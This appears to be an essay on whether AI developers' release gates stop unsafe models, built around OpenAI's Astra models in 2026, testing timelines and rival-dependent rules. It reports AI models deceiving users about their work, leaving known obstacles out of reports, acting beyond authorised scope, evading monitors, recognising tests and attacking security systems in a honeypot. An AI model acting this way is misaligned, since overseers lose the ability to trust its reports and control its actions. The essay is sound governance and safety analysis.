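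The invented company would probably have nothing to report about its Saturday jailbreak. But if it learned at 14:10 that Saturday that an attacker had used one of the tools to do lasting damage to a European power grid, its first report would be due by 14:10 on Monday. The full review would not finish until two days after that, so the lawyers would have to write the first report mainly from the incident log.

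## Whether release gates stop unsafe models

A release gate has worked if it stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, or delayed the release until the model had better safeguards. Outsiders rarely know what the company would have done without the gate. OpenAI's Astra models offer the best recent evidence, because between August and November 2026 the company delayed one, cancelled another and released a third, and gave its reasons each time.

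| Model | Main findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability. Better behaved in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor | Release on September 3, after a delay and with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more unauthorised action than GPT-6 Astra | Cancellation, which became public on September 28 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra in most tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports | Release in November |

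### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra for two reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Separately, on the night of August 6, staff concluded from several days of test results that they couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay.

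The release came 27 days after the announcement. In that time, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, trained the model to refuse more attack requests and held back its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a small set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". According to The Next Web (2026), the public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw by attacking it. Businesses had to switch the model on for their staff. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work.

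The capability threshold affected what OpenAI did. Staff saw a warning sign, and the company announced it within a day and changed the release as a result. However, OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

Some strong test results supported OpenAI's judgment. In its tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a honeypot test, which offers a model a tempting way to misbehave. It gave each model the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

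The honeypot result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions and had designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain which alignment tests its staff had built after training and how the honeypot related to that training. It also warned that a lack of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This information would have been more useful to readers on launch day, and an approver would have needed it before the launch.

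Critics focused on the weaker evidence. Transformer described a model with dangerous hacking skills that researchers "can't understand or confidently control", citing its ability to hide incriminating information and its frequent awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI said it released Astra anyway because the evasion had mostly appeared when testers told the model to evade the monitors, and because Astra broke fewer security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary tests. The company had also found no sign that the model concealed reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggested that it could hide only fairly simple plans.

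OpenAI's reply is reasonable if the behaviour tests are accurate, but the critics argue that they may not be. Those tests were OpenAI's main evidence that the loss of monitorability was acceptable, and the loss itself makes them harder to trust. There is no evidence, however, that Astra faked its results.

Many customers thought OpenAI was being too cautious. TechRadar reported that the staggered rollout frustrated users and that Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. An approver hears customers' complaints on the first day, but evidence that the safeguards were too weak may take months to appear or never appear at all.

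### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a substantial improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The model didn't follow its operators' instructions closely enough and, without asking permission, used outside tools and services in ways its task didn't require. It also showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had and hadn't done. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how well it reported its actions.

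This is the clearest public case of a release gate stopping a model from a leading developer. The model was close to launch, and OpenAI could have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. Such a deadline can push a company to cut testing short, but OpenAI gave up the launch.

Even so, it was a fairly easy case. A coding assistant that hides unfinished work and meddles with other apps is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons not to release it. The company was also already selling a strong alternative, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The decision is harder when customers love a model that testers distrust. OpenAI made the wrong choice in such a case in 2025, when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and there is no public example of it cancelling such a model since.

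Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Jain's explanation, as reported in the press, included no scores or pass mark, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no numerical limit on deception. Other executives could have looked at the same results, decided that monitoring would catch most of the bad behaviour, and released the model without breaking a published rule.

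OpenAI continued with another model from the 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about it on October 26. The addendum has sections on respecting warnings, resisting the honeypot and avoiding deception of users. OpenAI was therefore testing for the kinds of behaviour that had led it to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra, though passing those tests wouldn't show that engineers had found what caused the behaviour.

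### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, 50 days after news of the cancellation. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting on their work. For example, a model might tell a user it had finished a program without mentioning that it never got one of the tests to run.

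This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. There are at least two possible explanations for why OpenAI accepted it in GPT-6.2 Astra. The fault may have been much milder, and the other fault, acting without permission, may have gone. Or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept the fault after cancelling one launch. A chart of all three Astra models on the same deception test would help settle this. Without the cancelled model's scores, readers can compare GPT-6.2 Astra only with GPT-6 Astra, the model that passed.

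Testing did lead to changes before the release. OpenAI found that both new models had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests, which restored some of the lost resistance. It also strengthened its monitoring because GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting this instead of arguing that the model fell below the threshold, but didn't expect the extra protection to be enough "if it mattered most".

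On other measures, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and it was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI had promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit but never said what the limit was, so it may still have kept that promise.

Mowshowitz also argued that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on safety. As models get better at recognising tests, the same score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. As they take on longer and riskier work, they also need to behave better to be equally safe. This seems right, and it shows a weakness in requiring only that a new model be at least as safe as the last one. That requirement would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it wouldn't stop a series of models that each match the previous one's scores while the tests become less reliable.

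### Time to test

Reports of shrinking test periods began well before Astra. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

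OpenAI defended itself by saying it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Software can replay 54,000 coding tasks faster than a team of people could do a few hundred, so a week of testing in 2026 may produce more evidence than a month did in 2023. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. People are more likely to find new ones when they have time to experiment, which extra computers don't give them.

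Outside testers were still short of time in September 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks for its own safety work, yet Apollo Research had only three days with the model, and the UK AI Security Institute couldn't finish its work on monitoring. A longer delay doesn't help outside testers much if the company spends nearly all of it changing the model. To give them more time, the company would have to freeze the release candidate earlier and leave out improvements its engineers make after that.

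Developers have also released models before publishing the evidence. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. When a card is late, the tests may still have been done on time, but nobody outside the company can check whether the approvers had the results before the launch. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and those that don't can now be fined rather than just criticized.

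Rivals' schedules may explain some of the hurry, although motives are hard to prove. OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024, perhaps to upstage Google or perhaps because the model was ready. But competition alone probably did not set OpenAI's schedule, because the company slowed Astra in August and gave up GPT-6.1 the day before a conference.

### Rules that depend on rivals

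Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its rules because of what competitors do. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Preparedness Framework covers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself, on three conditions:

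- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause but kept a narrower promise to delay. This applied only if the company's leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under such a promise, when several companies are nearly level, each can honestly conclude that it isn't ahead, and none has to delay.

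Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The others would gain customers, money and influence over AI regulation, while the developer that paused would lose the chance to study the most capable models.

This argument holds only if enough users switch to the rival's model. Let r be the harm that a careful developer's model would cause if released, and R the greater harm that a rival's model would cause with the same number of users. If the careful developer holds its model back and a share s of its users switch to the rival, this prevents harm r but adds harm sR. Holding back therefore does more harm than good only if s is greater than r/R. If the rival's model is three times as harmful, more than a third of the users would have to switch.

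The argument no longer holds if the careful developer responds to competition by cutting its safeguards to the rival's level. In the formula, r then rises to equal R, and holding back reduces harm unless every user switches. The argument therefore supports releasing a well-protected model, but not weakening its protection. This makes OpenAI's third condition the most valuable of the three, because it stops the company from copying its least careful competitor.

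If no rival's model poses the danger yet, R is zero and the argument gives no reason to release. The argument is also weak against a short delay, since few customers change supplier within a month. But it is strong against a permanent halt by one company in a close race, because most of that company's customers would eventually leave. The formula ignores that a public delay might persuade a regulator or a rival to be more careful too, which could strengthen the case for waiting.

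Critics reply that such clauses defeat the purpose of the gate, because competition is strongest when several companies are close to the same dangerous capability, which is also when a firm limit matters most. A developer under that pressure also has to estimate r, R and s for itself, and has an obvious reason to conclude that its rivals are reckless and its customers would leave. If every framework has a clause like this, one careless release can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI would still have to remain somewhat safer than the careless developer, but the difference could be very small.

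OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its clause for GPT-6 Astra. Using it would have required OpenAI to acknowledge the change, and the company instead justified the release by the strength of its safeguards. The delay in August is modest evidence against the strongest claims about competition, because a leading developer slowed down on its own and stayed among the leaders. The delay doesn't show what a company would do if waiting set it back a year.

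### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives AI developers letter grades for safety. A panel of independent experts bases the grades on public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. The July 2026 edition found gaps, already described, in OpenAI's testing before internal use and in Google DeepMind's account of who can halt a deployment.

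Such grades are more useful for finding gaps than for predicting whether a company will stop a bad release. The experts can see whether a policy names a decision-maker, but not how that person behaves when a launch is close. A company could raise its grade by rewriting its policy and still approve the same models. The survey helps because it covers practice, but the companies choose what to answer.

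In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report and judged that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a related assessment, METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could have helped other developers move faster. That month, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

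If METR is right, Anthropic's approvers used too low an estimate of the risk. A report that understates a risk can still pass every formal step. METR's review corrected the public account about three months later, which is slow for a model already in use but soon enough to inform the next report.

It is easier to check whether a company followed its release rules than whether it judged a model's risks well, but even compliance can be hard to settle. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore California's new law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards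 only for models that could also work by themselves over long periods.

An outside auditor might accept or reject OpenAI's reading of the rule, but would prefer not to have to decide. A release rule gives little protection if the company can interpret it after seeing the model. Anthropic's yearly check of its procedures avoids part of this problem because the checker doesn't work for the company.

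### What software surveys can tell us

Far more data exists on approving ordinary software than on approving AI models, and much of it is unfavorable to gates. DORA's 2019 survey linked outside approval to slower delivery but not to fewer failures. Respondents whose significant changes needed such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. Teams did better when people clearly understood how to get a change approved, so the survey isn't evidence against having an approval process.

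DORA attributes this partly to the larger batches that slow approval encourages. Board members may also know less about a change than the engineers who wrote it. If full reviews are slow and painful, an AI developer will probably put more changes into each model. A director who reads a summary the night before a launch is unlikely to notice what the testers missed.

But the survey can't establish that the boards caused the poor performance. A bank with fragile old systems may deliver software slowly, suffer a failure, and set up a board in response. The board would then appear alongside poor performance even if it prevented further failures. Respondents also reported on their own organisations, and engineers who dislike waiting for a board may judge it harshly.

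The bigger problem is that DORA counted failures without giving much weight to their severity. This works for software that a team can fix in an afternoon, but it can hide the main benefit of a safety gate, which is to prevent a few very bad outcomes.

Suppose that 1 in 10 changes fails and 1 in 1,000 failures is a disaster. An ordinary failure costs 1 unit and a disaster costs 10,000. A board that prevents only half the disasters reduces the failure rate from 10% to 9.995%, which is too small a difference for a survey to detect. Yet it cuts the expected cost per 1,000 changes from about 1,100 units to about 600. Researchers could correctly report that they found no effect on the failure rate, and a company that abolished its board as a result would nearly double its expected losses.

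The example shows only that if real boards do prevent disasters, the survey couldn't have detected it. DORA's findings probably apply quite well to a system prompt edit or a small update to a hosted model, since engineers can reverse the change quickly, but they apply poorly to a weight release or a model with Critical hacking ability. An approver could reasonably use the findings to argue for fewer full reviews, but not for weaker reviews in cases like these.

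### The releases nobody hears about

The public record makes release gates look less effective than they are, because outsiders see the bad models a company releases but seldom the ones it stops. A company has little reason to announce that it spent heavily on a model that gave its testers deceptive answers. The announcement could look like a failure to investors, give competitors useful information, and lead customers to doubt the model they already have.

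The few known cases came out in unusual ways. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee described two formal delays only when testifying in a lawsuit. A newspaper revealed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI still hasn't publicly named the model, and outsiders might never have learned of it if it had misbehaved without attacking another company.

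There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Companies may want credit for stopping a model for safety reasons, but they will rarely mention a warning they ignored if no accident followed. Some cancellations that companies attribute to safety may also have had commercial causes, such as high running costs or disappointing results. The stops that become public may therefore be those that make the company look best.

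Releases alone reveal little about how well a gate works. Suppose two companies each release one dangerous model in a year. At the first, testers stopped three of four dangerous candidates. At the second, engineers happened to produce only one dangerous candidate, and testers let it through. The companies' public records are identical, but if each had four dangerous candidates the next year, the first would probably stop most of them and the second would release all four.

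Developers could show how often their release gates change or stop a release by publishing counts. Every six months, a company could report how many release candidates entered full review and how many it approved unchanged, approved with new conditions, delayed or cancelled. It wouldn't have to name the models or reveal technical secrets. A company could still inflate its count of rejections by submitting candidates it never expected to approve, so an outside reviewer would need to read a sample of the files.

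Retesting old models is another way to find out what a gate missed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed OpenAI's review and went on general release in July 2026. Weeks later, in the new honeypot test, it tried to attack security systems more than half the time. The original approvers therefore lacked an important fact about the model. This doesn't prove that the release was a mistake, because OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. A developer that ran each new safety test on its last three released models would learn how often its approvers had been missing such facts.

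A company could also test the gate directly by having engineers train a model to have a hidden fault, such as lying about failed tasks, and submit it as an ordinary release candidate without telling the testers. If the testers miss the fault, the company has found a weakness in its review without endangering customers. One trial would prove little, but if testers caught only 6 of 20 planted faults, the approvers would know not to put much trust in a clean report.
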